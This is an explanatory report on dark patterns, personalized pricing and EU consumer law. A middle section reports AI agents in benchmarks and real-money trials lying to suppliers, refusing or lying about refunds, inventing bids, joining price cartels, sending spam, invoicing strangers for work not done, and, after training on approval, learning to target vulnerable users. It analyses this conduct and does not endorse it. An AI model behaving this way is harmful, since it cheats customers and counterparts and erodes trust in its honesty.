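The StubHub buyers saw the full price before they paid and could still have left. Suppose a ticket is listed at $100, a $15 fee appears at checkout, and the person who buys it would have refused if the page had said $115 from the start. If they would have been right to refuse, the ticket is worth less than $115 to them. But they were willing to pay $100 when they clicked on it, so it's probably worth at least that much. In that case, the late fee increased their spending by $115 but left them at most $15 worse off, plus any wasted time, so the extra revenue is more than seven times their largest possible monetary loss.

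A dark pattern's effect on consumer surplus depends on what the extra purchases are really worth to the people who make them. At a fixed price *p*, the change is

$$\Delta CS = \sum_{i=1}^{100} (u_i - p)\,(y_i^{D} - y_i^{0}) \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{100} h_i$$

where *uᵢ* is again what the subscription is really worth to shopper *i*. The terms *yᵢᴰ* and *yᵢ⁰* are 1 if the shopper buys from the page with the dark pattern and from the plain page, respectively, and 0 otherwise, and *hᵢ* is the cost of the time and annoyance the pattern causes. An experiment on page designs estimates the average difference between *yᵢᴰ* and *yᵢ⁰*. It usually provides no information about *uᵢ*. If a dark pattern sells ten more subscriptions at $10, the shoppers lose $100 when the subscription is worthless to them and $20 when it is worth $8. They gain $20 when it is worth $12 and they would otherwise have overlooked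 it. The sales records are identical in all three cases.

Counting extra sales can also understate the harm, because a seller that can mislead people may change its price. In the original market, with sixty shoppers willing to pay $10 and forty willing to pay $20, the best single price was $10. Suppose a false claim that the offer is about to end would persuade fifteen of the low payers to buy at $20. The agent would then raise the price to $20, because selling 55 subscriptions would earn it $1,100 instead of $1,000. The forty high payers would lose $400 of surplus, and the fifteen misled shoppers would lose $10 each. The other 45 would stop buying, but they had no surplus to lose. Shoppers would lose $550 in total, while the seller would earn $100 more. An experiment that held the price at $20 throughout would have shown only the fifteen extra sales and the $150 loss.

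Blake and colleagues found that sellers on StubHub responded to the hidden fees by listing higher-quality tickets. Even buyers who weren't confused by the fees therefore faced a different selection, which makes the welfare effect harder to calculate.

### Subscriptions that nobody renews on purpose

A company can keep earning money from a subscription after the customer has stopped wanting it. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) detected this in the records of a large payment-card network. Subscriptions usually renew automatically, but when a bank replaces a customer's card, for instance because it has expired, the customer often has to enter the new details or the subscription ends. For the ten services in the study, cancellations were much higher in the months when cards were replaced.

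NBER's *Consumer Inattention and Subscription Renewals* includes data on customers whose payment cards were replaced a year after they signed up. The share still subscribed drops suddenly, then returns to its earlier, slower decline, and is around 35% after two years. The sudden drop suggests that a backlog of customers had been paying for subscriptions they would not have chosen to renew.

A simple model shows how the drop can reveal inattention. Suppose 20 of 100 subscribers no longer want the service. If all 20 drop out in the month their cards change, but only 2 cancel in an ordinary month, an unwilling subscriber has about a one in ten chance of noticing and canceling in any given month. On average, such a person makes ten unwanted payments before leaving, which brings the seller $100 at $10 a month.

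Einav and colleagues estimated two fuller models, one in which people forget about their subscriptions and one in which canceling takes effort. They concluded that these obstacles roughly double sellers' revenue on average, if the number of people who sign up stays the same. In their 2023 version, which used only the inattention model, they put the increase at between 14% and more than 200%. In that version, they also found more inattention among people who had taken cash advances on their cards, which they treated as a sign of low financial sophistication.

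These are estimates of revenue, and the loss to customers could be much smaller. Someone who makes ten unwanted monthly payments of $10 loses $100 if the service is worthless to them, but only $20 if they get $8 of value from it each month. In *Discussion*, a set of slides about the study, the economist Avner Strulov-Shlain calls the amount of revenue from unwilling customers bad, but "unclear just how bad". Strulov-Shlain also points out that renewing may take effort, just as canceling does. Some people who let a subscription lapse when their card changed may have liked it slightly, but not enough to find the new card number. A model that counts them all as unwilling would overstate the problem.

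The condition that the number of sign-ups stays the same also matters. If inertia makes each new subscriber worth twice as much, sellers have a reason to compete for subscribers with free trials and low introductory prices. Attentive customers could then benefit at the expense of forgetful ones. Customers who know they tend to forget might refuse to sign up.

People forget subscriptions that they could cancel with one click, so inertia doesn't require a dark pattern. But inertia gives a revenue-optimizing agent a strong reason to add one if it controls the cancellation page, because each extra step that makes customers put off canceling brings in more payments.

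### A platform that knows what people misjudge

The experiments so far take the mistake as given and measure its effect. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) models what a platform would do if it could predict from its data where people would make mistakes. In the model, a platform repeatedly offers a user one of several products, and the user slowly learns from experience how good each one is. Some products are "glossy", meaning that their features make them look better than they are for a while. By observing many similar users, the platform can learn which products are glossy before the next user does.

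Whether this knowledge helps or harms the user depends on how long the gloss lasts. Suppose a platform can offer a shopper one of two subscriptions for a year. The plain one costs $10 a month and is worth $12 a month to the shopper. The glossy one costs $20 a month and is worth $4, but it looks worth the price until the gloss wears off. The shopper then cancels and never returns. The plain subscription earns the platform $120 over the year. If the gloss lasts three months, the glossy one earns $60, so the platform recommends the plain one and the shopper gains $24. If the gloss lasts nine months, the glossy one earns $180, so the platform recommends it and the shopper loses $144.

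A platform that couldn't tell the two products apart might have recommended either. Better data therefore help the shopper when gloss fades quickly, because they help the platform avoid products that will soon disappoint, but they make manipulation profitable when gloss lasts. Brookings' *A model of behavioral manipulation*, which summarizes the work, describes short-lived gloss as equivalent to users discovering and correcting their mistakes.

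Acemoglu and colleagues also find that manipulation can get worse as the number of products increases, because the platform can offer more products that are glossy but low in quality. This contradicts the usual assumption that more choice is good for consumers. The result is theoretical, and its practical importance depends on how long people misjudge products. A diner may realize within an hour that a restaurant is bad, but someone who buys an overpriced insurance policy may never find out, because they may never make a claim.

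### Picking the pattern for the person

The experiments on sign-ups, cookie banners and ticket fees assigned designs at random rather than matching them to individuals. An agent that could predict which pattern works on whom would get a larger effect from the same set of patterns. For example, a countdown might win ten extra sales from half the shoppers but lose five by annoying the other half. A pre-ticked box might win eight sales from the second half and have no effect on the first. Showing everyone the countdown would gain five sales, and showing everyone the box would gain eight. Showing each half the pattern that works on it would gain eighteen.

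In the field and laboratory results, education predicted susceptibility to the mild pattern and cash advances predicted inattention to subscriptions, so such data might help an agent predict how people will react. Personalization could also reduce the backlash that Luguri and Strahilevitz found, because an agent could use the aggressive design only on people who were unlikely to complain. How much the agent would gain depends on how accurately it can predict individual reactions, and an average difference between two groups may not predict one person's reaction well. Personalizing a pattern adds little where nearly everyone reacts the same way, as they might to a well-hidden fee.

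### Adding up the losses

Official estimates of the total harm cover much more than dark patterns. In its 2024 Fitness Check, a review of whether EU consumer law was still adequate online, the European Commission estimated that problems in the digital environment cost consumers €7.9 billion a year, or about €18 for each of the EU's 450 million consumers. The Commission found the greatest harm among younger people and called its estimate conservative. The figure covers financial harm but not lost time or effects on mental health.

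The impact assessment for the Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed in November 2026, gives a larger estimate. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, reports that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time. That is about €30 per consumer. EUbusiness' *New EU rules on consumer fairness to protect consumers online* (2026) puts the savings at "up to" €13.7 billion, and Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026) attributes them to the act and a reform of enforcement together. The package also covers influencer marketing, addictive design and gambling-like features in games, so only part of the saving would come from limits on dark patterns.

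The first number estimates existing financial losses, while the second estimates the harm new rules could prevent and includes time as well as money. Estimating preventable harm also requires assumptions about how many companies will obey the rules and how much of the harm will stop when they do. The €5.8 billion difference therefore doesn't show that harm rose by that amount in two years.

Including the value of lost time can raise the total substantially. If each of the 450 million consumers lost one hour a year to obstructive pages, the total would rise by €4.5 billion at €10 an hour, or €9 billion at €20. Lost time still harms consumers, but sales data don't capture it. For example, they would show no unwanted purchase by a customer who spent forty minutes successfully canceling a subscription.

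Some of that time may also benefit the customer. In a Mondaq comment on the planned act, economic advisers who have worked on such cases argue that a design can serve legitimate needs of both the business and its customers, so an assessment should consider its overall effect. A screen that offers half price during a cancellation wastes the time of customers who have firmly decided to leave, but it saves money for those who would happily stay at the lower price.

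## Do AI agents told to maximize revenue exploit customers?

Some do, at least in simulated businesses. Language models told to maximize profit have ignored refund requests, lied about paying refunds and invented rival offers. But conduct varies widely between models, and the one that earned the most on the best-known test never lied. Experiments that train a model on sales or customer ratings provide stronger evidence that pursuing results can teach deception, although their customers are simulated too.

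### A year with a vending machine

In *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, gives a language model $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a year. The model looks for suppliers online, negotiates with them by email, and decides what to stock and what to charge. Unhappy customers can write in at any time to demand refunds. Andon Labs tells the model that only its final bank balance will count, but doesn't ask it to deceive anyone.

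Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) has the newest detailed results on conduct. The table compares those three models with two slightly older ones. The balances are averages for models running a machine alone, but some of the conduct comes from the Arena, a version in which several agents compete at the same location.

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
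|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented supplier bids, paid almost no refunds |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds |

Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told another supplier that it was paying $1.00, a price it had requested from its current supplier and failed to get. The new supplier immediately matched the invented price.

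The victim there was a supplier, and a model that bluffs in a negotiation with another business won't necessarily lie to shoppers. Refunds are better evidence of how models treat customers. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds over six Arena games, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. In one game, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money because there was no clear penalty.

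It didn't save much, since GPT-5.6 Sol's refunds came to about $109 a game and its average balance when running a machine alone was $9,619. The refund totals are also a crude measure, because they don't show how many requests each model received or how many were justified. The model may well have been right about the penalty, though. Andon Labs lists the day of the week, the season, the weather and the price as influences on sales, but not a shop's reputation. A real shop that ignored its customers would risk bad reviews and disputed card payments.

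Claude models have deceived customers about refunds for most of 2026, with one exception. Radio Royal reported that in February, Opus 4.6 congratulated itself on saving hundreds of dollars through "refund avoidance". Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview lied about paying refunds, but reports no such deception by Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 also earned much less, though mostly for reasons unrelated to refunds: it fell for scams, let its machine run out of stock and accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated. Like several other Claude models, it still joined price cartels with rival agents. These cartels harm buyers but do not involve personalized pricing.

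Opus 4.8 seemed to turn down a chance to misbehave in order to avoid punishment, whereas the older Sonnet 4.5 had given ethical reasons. Avoiding punishment protects customers only where the model predicts it will be punished. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Fable 5 considered skipping a payment because customers were "part of the simulation anyway", but refused to commit insurance fraud even when the testers tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that Fable 5's limits depend on how easily someone could detect the misconduct, not on how much harm it would do.

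### Training on sales and ratings

Vending-Bench tests models as their developers released them. Other researchers have trained models on sales outcomes and then examined what the models learned.

*Learning to Sell* (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model in a simulated market with several products and buyers, rewarding it for the seller's surplus, which is the seller's part of the gains from trade. The model learned to find out how much buyers valued the products and to match each buyer with the most profitable item. It captured more surplus than general-purpose models with over a trillion parameters, which tended to accept low-margin deals early.

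This amounts to personalized pricing through conversation, and it needs no stored customer data. In the original market of the running example, an agreeable model might sell to all 100 shoppers at $10. A model that had learned to screen buyers would keep asking questions until it could tell which 40 would pay $20, and it could charge them up to $400 more in total without making a false statement.

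In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over simulated audiences, including shoppers reading sales pitches. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%, even though the models were explicitly told to stay truthful. These are relative increases, so if 50 of every 500 pitches had been deceptive before training, 57 would have been deceptive afterwards. The increase in deception was much larger for social media posts, where a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. The result doesn't prove that the deceptive pitches caused the extra sales, because training may also have improved the pitches in other ways.

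In an earlier experiment, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models using simulated users' approval as the reward, as a company might train a chatbot on customers' thumbs-up ratings (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while treating everyone else properly.

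In the running example, that would be two shoppers out of 100. An inspector who read ten random conversations would miss both of them about 81% of the time. The average shopper's experience would look almost perfect, and the two victims might be satisfied as well, since the training rewarded their approval. These results come from rewarding approval, not revenue, so they don't show what a sales agent would learn. But a purchase, like a thumbs-up, can come from a misled customer as well as a well-informed one.

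### Told to, rewarded for it, or copying others

An agent may invent a shortage for any of three reasons. The seller may have told it to exploit customers. Training may have rewarded it for sales, and inventing shortages increased sales. Or it may have copied a trick that human salespeople often use and that appears throughout its training text. The remedy depends on the cause. A seller can quickly delete a bad instruction, but would have to change the reward to address the second cause. An agent that copies common practice may mislead customers even when nobody has asked it to sell anything.

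*DarkBench* (2025) is relevant to the third cause because the models it tested had no sales target. The researchers wrote 660 prompts to provoke six kinds of manipulative reply, such as favoring the developer's own products or encouraging the user to keep chatting. They gave the prompts to 14 models and had other language models judge the replies. The judges found manipulation in about 48% of cases. Because the prompts were meant to provoke manipulation, this figure doesn't measure how often it occurs in ordinary conversations. It also doesn't isolate the effect of copying, because developers usually train chatbots on human ratings before release, and those ratings may have rewarded flattery and persistence.

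Models also differ in how hard they sell by default. In *What Makes a Sale?* (2026), six models played both sellers and buyers in a simulated store with 120 products. Assertive and friendly sellers such as Qwen3-235B sold more than reserved ones such as GPT-5.4. A company that tried several models and kept the one with the highest revenue would therefore tend to end up with a pushy one, even if nobody had told it to be pushy or trained it on sales.

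An experiment can separate the causes by varying the instruction and the training independently. Suppose the seller's agent talks to the same 100 shoppers under four conditions, and a researcher counts the conversations in which it invents a shortage. With made-up numbers, the results might look like this:

| | Told to help customers | Told to maximize revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on sales | 4 | 10 |
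| After training on sales | 12 | 25 |

The 4 in the top left measures the model's existing habit, without the training or the revenue instruction. The instruction alone adds 6 and the training alone adds 8. Together they add 21, which is 7 more than the sum of their separate effects, so in this case training has also made the model react more strongly to the instruction. A third column, in which the seller orders the model to exploit customers, would show how much worse such an order could make the model's behavior.

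El and Zou compared performance before and after training, which is a comparison between the rows. The result supports the second cause, and the instruction to stay truthful makes the first unlikely. Williams and Carroll's results also support the second cause, since the targeting emerged during training. *Learning to Sell* compares a specially trained model with different general-purpose ones, so other differences between the models could explain some of the gap.

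Vending-Bench covers only the top right cell. Every model gets the same goal, and Andon Labs doesn't train any of them on the vending machine's profits. The differences between models show that the goal alone doesn't determine conduct, but they can't show whether Opus 5 ignored refunds because of the instruction, because its developer had earlier rewarded something that led to this, or because many real companies do the same. The wording of the instruction may have mattered a good deal. Radio Royal attributed Opus 4.6's conduct to being told to do whatever it takes. According to an online summary titled *Andon Labs*, the Arena instructions for Mythos Preview threatened underperforming agents with shutdown. Running the same year with a neutral instruction would be a simple way to test whether the wording mattered.

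*Selling in the Wild* (2026), a study with real shoppers, comes closer to isolating the effect of training. It describes a comparison between Javo, a model trained on commercial conversations, and a leading general model. Both get the same interface, product search, instructions and safeguards, so any difference in sales must come from the models. The main measure is revenue per visitor, but counting the false statements in both sets of conversations would also show any difference in honesty.

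### Customers with agents of their own

Customers can also use AI agents to shop. These agents won't feel rushed by a countdown and can read all the small print, but they may have weaknesses that people don't. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market in which customers' agents search, ask questions, negotiate and pay, while businesses' agents answer them. The customers' agents strongly favored the first offer they received, which gave fast replies an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as that of better quality. A seller could exploit this bias by replying first, without deceiving anyone.

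Sellers might also adapt to the particular AI agent that is buying. In *What Makes a Sale?*, the model with the highest sales overall wasn't the best seller to every buyer. A selling agent that could recognize which model was shopping, perhaps from its writing style, could choose the pitch that worked best on that model. Its offers would then be personalized to the software rather than to the software's owner, who would be the one paying.

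How well a buying agent protects a customer from hidden fees depends partly on how precisely the customer has said what they want. Take the earlier example of a $100 ticket with a $15 fee that appears at checkout. If the customer has set a limit of $110, a careful agent will stop there, regardless of the time already spent. If the customer has only asked for a ticket to the show, the agent may treat the fee as one more step and pay it.

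Customers' agents can behave badly too. *How Far Will AI Assistants Go for a Refund They Can’t Get?* (Vals AI, 2026) tested six assistants that were trying to recover £350 for a train ticket after the 28-day claim deadline. The researchers intercepted the assistants' emails and simulated the replies. Fable 5.1 told five organizations about an illness in the customer's family and falsely blamed it for the late request. Gemini 3.8 Flash invented reasons why the customer couldn't complete a bank's identity checks. Grok 4.7 sent 187 messages in 15 simulated days, including 50 to the office of a member of parliament.

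None of these assistants was trying to raise a seller's revenue, yet they made the same kinds of false statement as the vending agents. This suggests that part of the problem is that agents tend to cut corners to reach a goal, whoever set it. Assistants can also put their own customers at risk, as when one revealed a family illness, which a seller that personalizes prices would find valuable to know.

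### From simulated shops to real ones

Simulated customers are a weak basis for predicting what real ones will do. *Sell More, Play Less* (2026) scored 15 models on selling skill using two different customer simulators. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.57 in Chinese and 0.24 in English, so English scores from one simulator explained about 6% of the variation in scores from the other. If changing the simulated customer can shift the models' relative scores this much, it could also change which sales tactics work, including dishonest ones.

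The models sometimes identify the customers as simulated, as Fable 5's remark shows, so they may treat real people better than Vending-Bench suggests. But an agent that mistook a real shop for a test might disregard its customers' interests.

Researchers have begun to give agents real money. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) gave each of seven models $300, a computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that service providers blocked it, then invoiced strangers a total of more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from an online forum and sent them spam. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices immediately, and none of the agents earned any revenue. Unlike a simulation, the test recorded how agents treated real people, but because they all received the same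 instruction, it can't show whether a more careful instruction would have prevented the invoices.

*AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, from December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five real businesses, with $1,000 per business. The rules required easy refunds and banned unsolicited messages, which ruled out some of the worst conduct from the earlier tests. All 15 businesses lost money, and together they made only 12 sales. A business selling same-day funeral programs made two of those sales, and its customers are likely to be in a hurry and unlikely to compare prices. Twelve sales are far too few to estimate how often an agent exploits its customers.

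Anthropic let Claude manage a small shop in its office, where it set the prices and answered employees' messages. By August 2025, AI agents were running seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that an older version of Claude running a real shop promised refunds it never processed, though this may have been incompetence.

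In another shop, customers exploited the agent. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) describes how Wall Street Journal journalists talked it into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock. Office workers and reporters who know they are dealing with an experiment have good reason to test its limits, but a customer who needs a train ticket tonight probably won't try to.

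The larger commercial trials measure clicks or revenue. The advertising model that Jiang and colleagues tested with nearly 35,000 advertisers drew more clicks, and *Selling in the Wild* measures revenue. Neither figure shows whether the agent helped customers choose or misled them. To find out, a company would have to compare what the agent said with the facts it had at the time, then check how many buyers later complained, returned the product or stopped using it. Retention agents need a separate test, because customers they mislead may keep paying and so look loyal in the seller's records.

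## What do the EU tests say, and how have they been enforced?

EU law has four tests that can apply to personalized prices or manipulative interfaces, and they work much better on interfaces than on prices. A seller that charges one shopper $10 and another $20 for the same subscription usually complies if it tells them that their prices are personalized. On 11 November 2026 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws and enforces some of them, proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would restrict such prices for minors and vulnerable people. The European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote, must agree on a text before it becomes law.

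### Unfair commercial practices

The EU's broadest test is in the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (*Directive 2005/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2005). It covers everything a business does to promote, sell or supply a product to consumers, including an agent's prices, page designs and chat messages.

A blacklist in the directive's annex names practices that are always unfair. One is rushing customers into a decision by falsely claiming that an offer will end very soon. In the earlier example, such a claim persuaded fifteen shoppers to pay $20 for a subscription worth $10 to them. An authority could act against the claim without showing that anyone believed it or lost money.

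If a practice is not on the list, an authority can apply the directive's rules on misleading and aggressive conduct, or its general clause. Under the general clause, a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and materially distorts, or is likely to materially distort, the economic behavior of the average consumer it reaches. Professional diligence is the skill and care that consumers can reasonably expect from a business in that trade. The directive defines material distortion as using a practice to "appreciably impair the consumer's ability to make an informed decision", causing them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. The version consolidated in September keeps this definition (European Union, 2026).

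A high price doesn't normally impair anyone's ability to make an informed decision. In the original market, the forty shoppers whom the agent charges $20 lose their surplus, but they see a true price for a product they understand, so the price doesn't distort their decision to buy. Hiding a $15 ticket fee until checkout is different, because it keeps people from comparing full prices, and the StubHub test suggests that this changes what they buy. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has read "decision" broadly. It held in 2013 that deciding to enter a shop counts, so a practice can be unfair even if the customer leaves without buying.

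Judges assess these effects against a legal benchmark, the average consumer. *Digital Regulation*, a guide by the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the standard definition as someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". Under the directive's preamble, the test is not statistical, so judges decide for themselves how such a person would typically react. In a 2024 case about an Italian lender that sold insurance alongside its loans, the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair even this person's decisions. A judge could therefore find that the mild dark pattern in Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment distorted the average consumer's behavior, although about three-quarters of the people who saw it still refused the offer.

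A practice that works on only a few people may need a different benchmark. Article 5(3), reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 5 Prohibition of unfair commercial practices*, protects clearly identifiable groups who are particularly vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". If the trader could have foreseen the effect, the court judges the practice from the perspective of an average member of the group.

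This suits toy advertising better than software that finds individual people's weaknesses. When Williams and Carroll's models targeted the vulnerable 2% of users, the average user would have noticed nothing, and in a real shop the victims might have no age, illness or other listed trait in common. *The exploitation of vulnerability through personalised marketing communication* (Strycharz and Duivenvoorde, 2021) found barriers to using EU consumer law against marketing that exploits personal weaknesses.

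The Commission has tried to narrow this gap through guidance, which doesn't bind the courts. According to a summary by the law firm Wiggin (2022), the Commission warns that sellers can use consumer data and constant testing to develop "personalised persuasion practices", which may be manipulative and therefore unfair. It also describes vulnerability as "dynamic and situational", so anyone could be vulnerable at some point. When a practice is highly personalized, authorities can use the person it targets as the benchmark. The Commission is more permissive about prices, which sellers can set freely as long as they inform customers properly.

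The rules on aggressive practices come closest to covering the FTC's example of a hotel that charges a traveler more because of a funeral. One factor in those rules is whether the trader knowingly exploits a misfortune grave enough to impair the customer's judgment. But an aggressive practice also requires harassment, coercion or undue influence, and it is hard to describe only quoting a higher price as any of these. The case would be stronger if the hotel's agent had also pressed the traveler to book within five minutes.

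### Telling customers that a price is personalized

Osborne Clarke explains that the Consumer Rights Directive requires sellers to say clearly when they have personalized a price through automated decision-making. The duty took effect in May 2022 and does not cover dynamic pricing.

This is a pure disclosure rule. The seller doesn't have to say which data it used, how much the price changed or whether it went up or down. The forty shoppers who see $20 would learn that their price is personalized, but not that most people pay half as much.

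EU equality law also bars sellers from basing prices on sensitive characteristics such as race or gender, as Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series Topic 3 Personalized Advertising and Pricing* notes. An agent could still use a proxy such as a postcode, although a court might treat the result as indirect discrimination.

### Platforms and manipulative AI

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services, bans platform interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise materially distort their ability to choose freely. It applies to marketplaces and social networks, but not to a shop that sells only its own goods. It also excludes any practice that the 2005 directive or data protection law already covers, so many sales tricks on platforms fall under those laws instead.

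The status of chatbots under this act is unsettled. Peers (2026) reports in *Digital Services Act* that the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026. OpenAI must therefore assess and reduce the service's systemic risks, but Article 25 applies to platforms, which are a separate category from search engines under the act.

Of the four laws, only the AI Act has a test written specifically for software. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans cover only systems that materially distort someone's behavior, or aim to, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The bans have applied since February 2025, and the maximum fine is €35 million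 or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

In its guidelines on these bans, also from February 2025, the Commission borrows the idea of material distortion from consumer law. It accepts that harm can be financial and considers how severe and lasting the harm is and how many people it affects. One of its examples is an algorithm that targets ads for predatory loans at people in low-income postcodes who are in desperate financial trouble. A shopper who pays $20 for a subscription worth $12 loses only $8, which is hard to call significant harm, even though the same loss across a million customers would total $8 million.

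These bans apply whether distorting people's behavior is the system's objective or just its effect, so a seller can't escape them by showing that it only told its agent to maximize revenue. The guidelines mention systems that learn to manipulate from their training data or from human feedback, as Williams and Carroll's models did.

### Fines and promises

The table lists some of the main EU cases on personalized prices and dark patterns. The French fines are based on cookie rules, and the fine on X is based on the Digital Services Act. The other cases are based mainly on consumer law.

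| Date | Authority and company | Finding | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Hungarian competition authority, Booking.com | Pressured customers with messages about high demand and misled them about free cancellation | HUF 2.5 billion fine (about €7 million) |
| January 2022 | French data protection authority, Google and Facebook | Made cookies harder to refuse than to accept | Fines of €150 million and €60 million |
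| July 2022 | Dutch consumer authority, Wish | Personalized prices without telling customers; showed fake discounts | Wish stopped both |
| March 2024 | Commission and national authorities, Tinder | Personalized prices without telling customers | Tinder promised to tell them |
| March 2024 | Polish consumer authority, Amazon | Misled customers about availability and delivery, partly with a countdown | Fine of nearly PLN 32 million (about €7 million) |
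| May 2024 | Dutch consumer authority, Epic Games | Pressured children to buy items in the game Fortnite and used misleading countdowns | €1.125 million fine |
| December 2025 | Commission, X | Deceived users about which accounts it had verified; broke two transparency rules | €120 million fine |

Both cases on personalized prices were about disclosure. Wish, an online marketplace, had based prices partly on customers' location and buying behavior, but chose to stop. The dating app Tinder had offered discounts to people who showed little interest in its premium service at the standard price, and until 2022 it had also set prices by age. It kept the discounts but promised to tell customers that an automated system personalized these offers, and why. The authorities did not find that any customer had paid too much.

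No published EU decision appears to have found a personalized price itself unfair. This is weak evidence that the prices were fair, because an authority that can prove a notice was missing has little reason to attempt the harder task of proving that the price was unfair. It also means that anyone programming an agent to avoid unfair prices has no decided case to work from.

Dark-pattern cases offer more guidance, partly because the facts are easier to establish. The French authority could count the clicks users needed, which was one to accept cookies and several to refuse them. In Fortnite, some items stayed on sale after the countdown had ended. A program could check for both problems before a page went live.

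Larger investigations take years. The Commission opened its case against X in December 2023 and fined the company almost two years later. The main design complaint was that anyone could pay for a blue check mark, which users might take as proof that X had verified who was behind the account. In July 2026 the Commission also objected to features such as infinite scrolling and autoplay on Instagram and Facebook. MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) describes this as a finding that the platforms' addictive design violates the Digital Services Act.

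The European Commission's press release of 3 December, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), concerns scam advertisements. The proceedings began in April 2024, and Meta can still contest the finding. The case is about Meta's alleged failure to stop fraudsters, so it would settle little about how a company may steer its own customers. No authority appears to have published a fine under either of the AI Act's manipulation bans.

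### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would repeal the 2005 directive and move its substance into a regulation, which would apply directly in all 27 member states instead of through separate national laws. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the Commission wants to pursue some large cross-border cases itself and can enforce only rules that apply directly.

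A new chapter would add nearly twenty specific obligations. Under Article 5(4)(c), breaking any of them would automatically be unfair, so an authority wouldn't also have to prove material distortion under the general clause. The rules would apply twelve months after the act entered into force.

Article 5(3) would change who counts as vulnerable. It would drop the reference to infirmity and cover disability, age, credulity or a "misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". A recently bereaved traveler might qualify without belonging to any traditional vulnerable group. Someone who is merely tired or short of money might not, because the circumstance must be grave enough to impair judgment.

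Article 10 would prohibit any online interface that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or to materially distort their economic behavior in some other way. The ban resembles Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, but it would apply to every trader with an online interface, including a shop that sells only its own goods. A blacklist would ban ten designs in all circumstances. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, they include fake notifications, deliberately complicated ways of refusing, and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. The Commission could add more by delegated act, a secondary law that it adopts under powers granted by the legislature.

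Article 12 would forbid advertising based on profiling if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor. It would also forbid using especially sensitive data, such as data on health or religion, to target advertisements to consumers of any age. Online platforms already face similar limits. In its impact assessment, the Commission had favored a broader ban on personalized advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but Article 12 doesn't contain one.

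Article 13 deals with personalized prices. It would prohibit them if all of the following are true:

- the price is based on profiling, which means using personal data to assess or predict something about the person;
- the consumer is a minor or vulnerable;
- the trader knows this with reasonable certainty;
- the pricing is "reasonably likely to cause harm".

Suppose ten of the forty shoppers who see the $20 price have recently lost a relative, and grief has seriously impaired their judgment. If the seller's database labels them as bereaved, the seller probably knows enough for Article 13. If the agent has only learned from their browsing that they are likely to accept $20, the seller can argue that it doesn't know they are vulnerable, and Article 13 would not oblige the seller to process more personal data to find out. Article 13 would not protect the other thirty shoppers, however much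 they paid.

The harm condition is also uncertain. Each bereaved shopper pays $10 more than the sixty low payers, but no more than the subscription is worth to them. If paying more than other people counts as harm, Article 13 would work almost like a rule against charging vulnerable customers more than others. Otherwise, an authority would need evidence of something worse, such as a purchase the shopper could not afford.

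Article 29 is meant to stop companies from evading the new chapter by banning any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance. A seller that offered the required choice but hid it in a long chat with its agent might break this rule without breaking the more specific rule requiring that choice. Courts would have to decide what undermines compliance.

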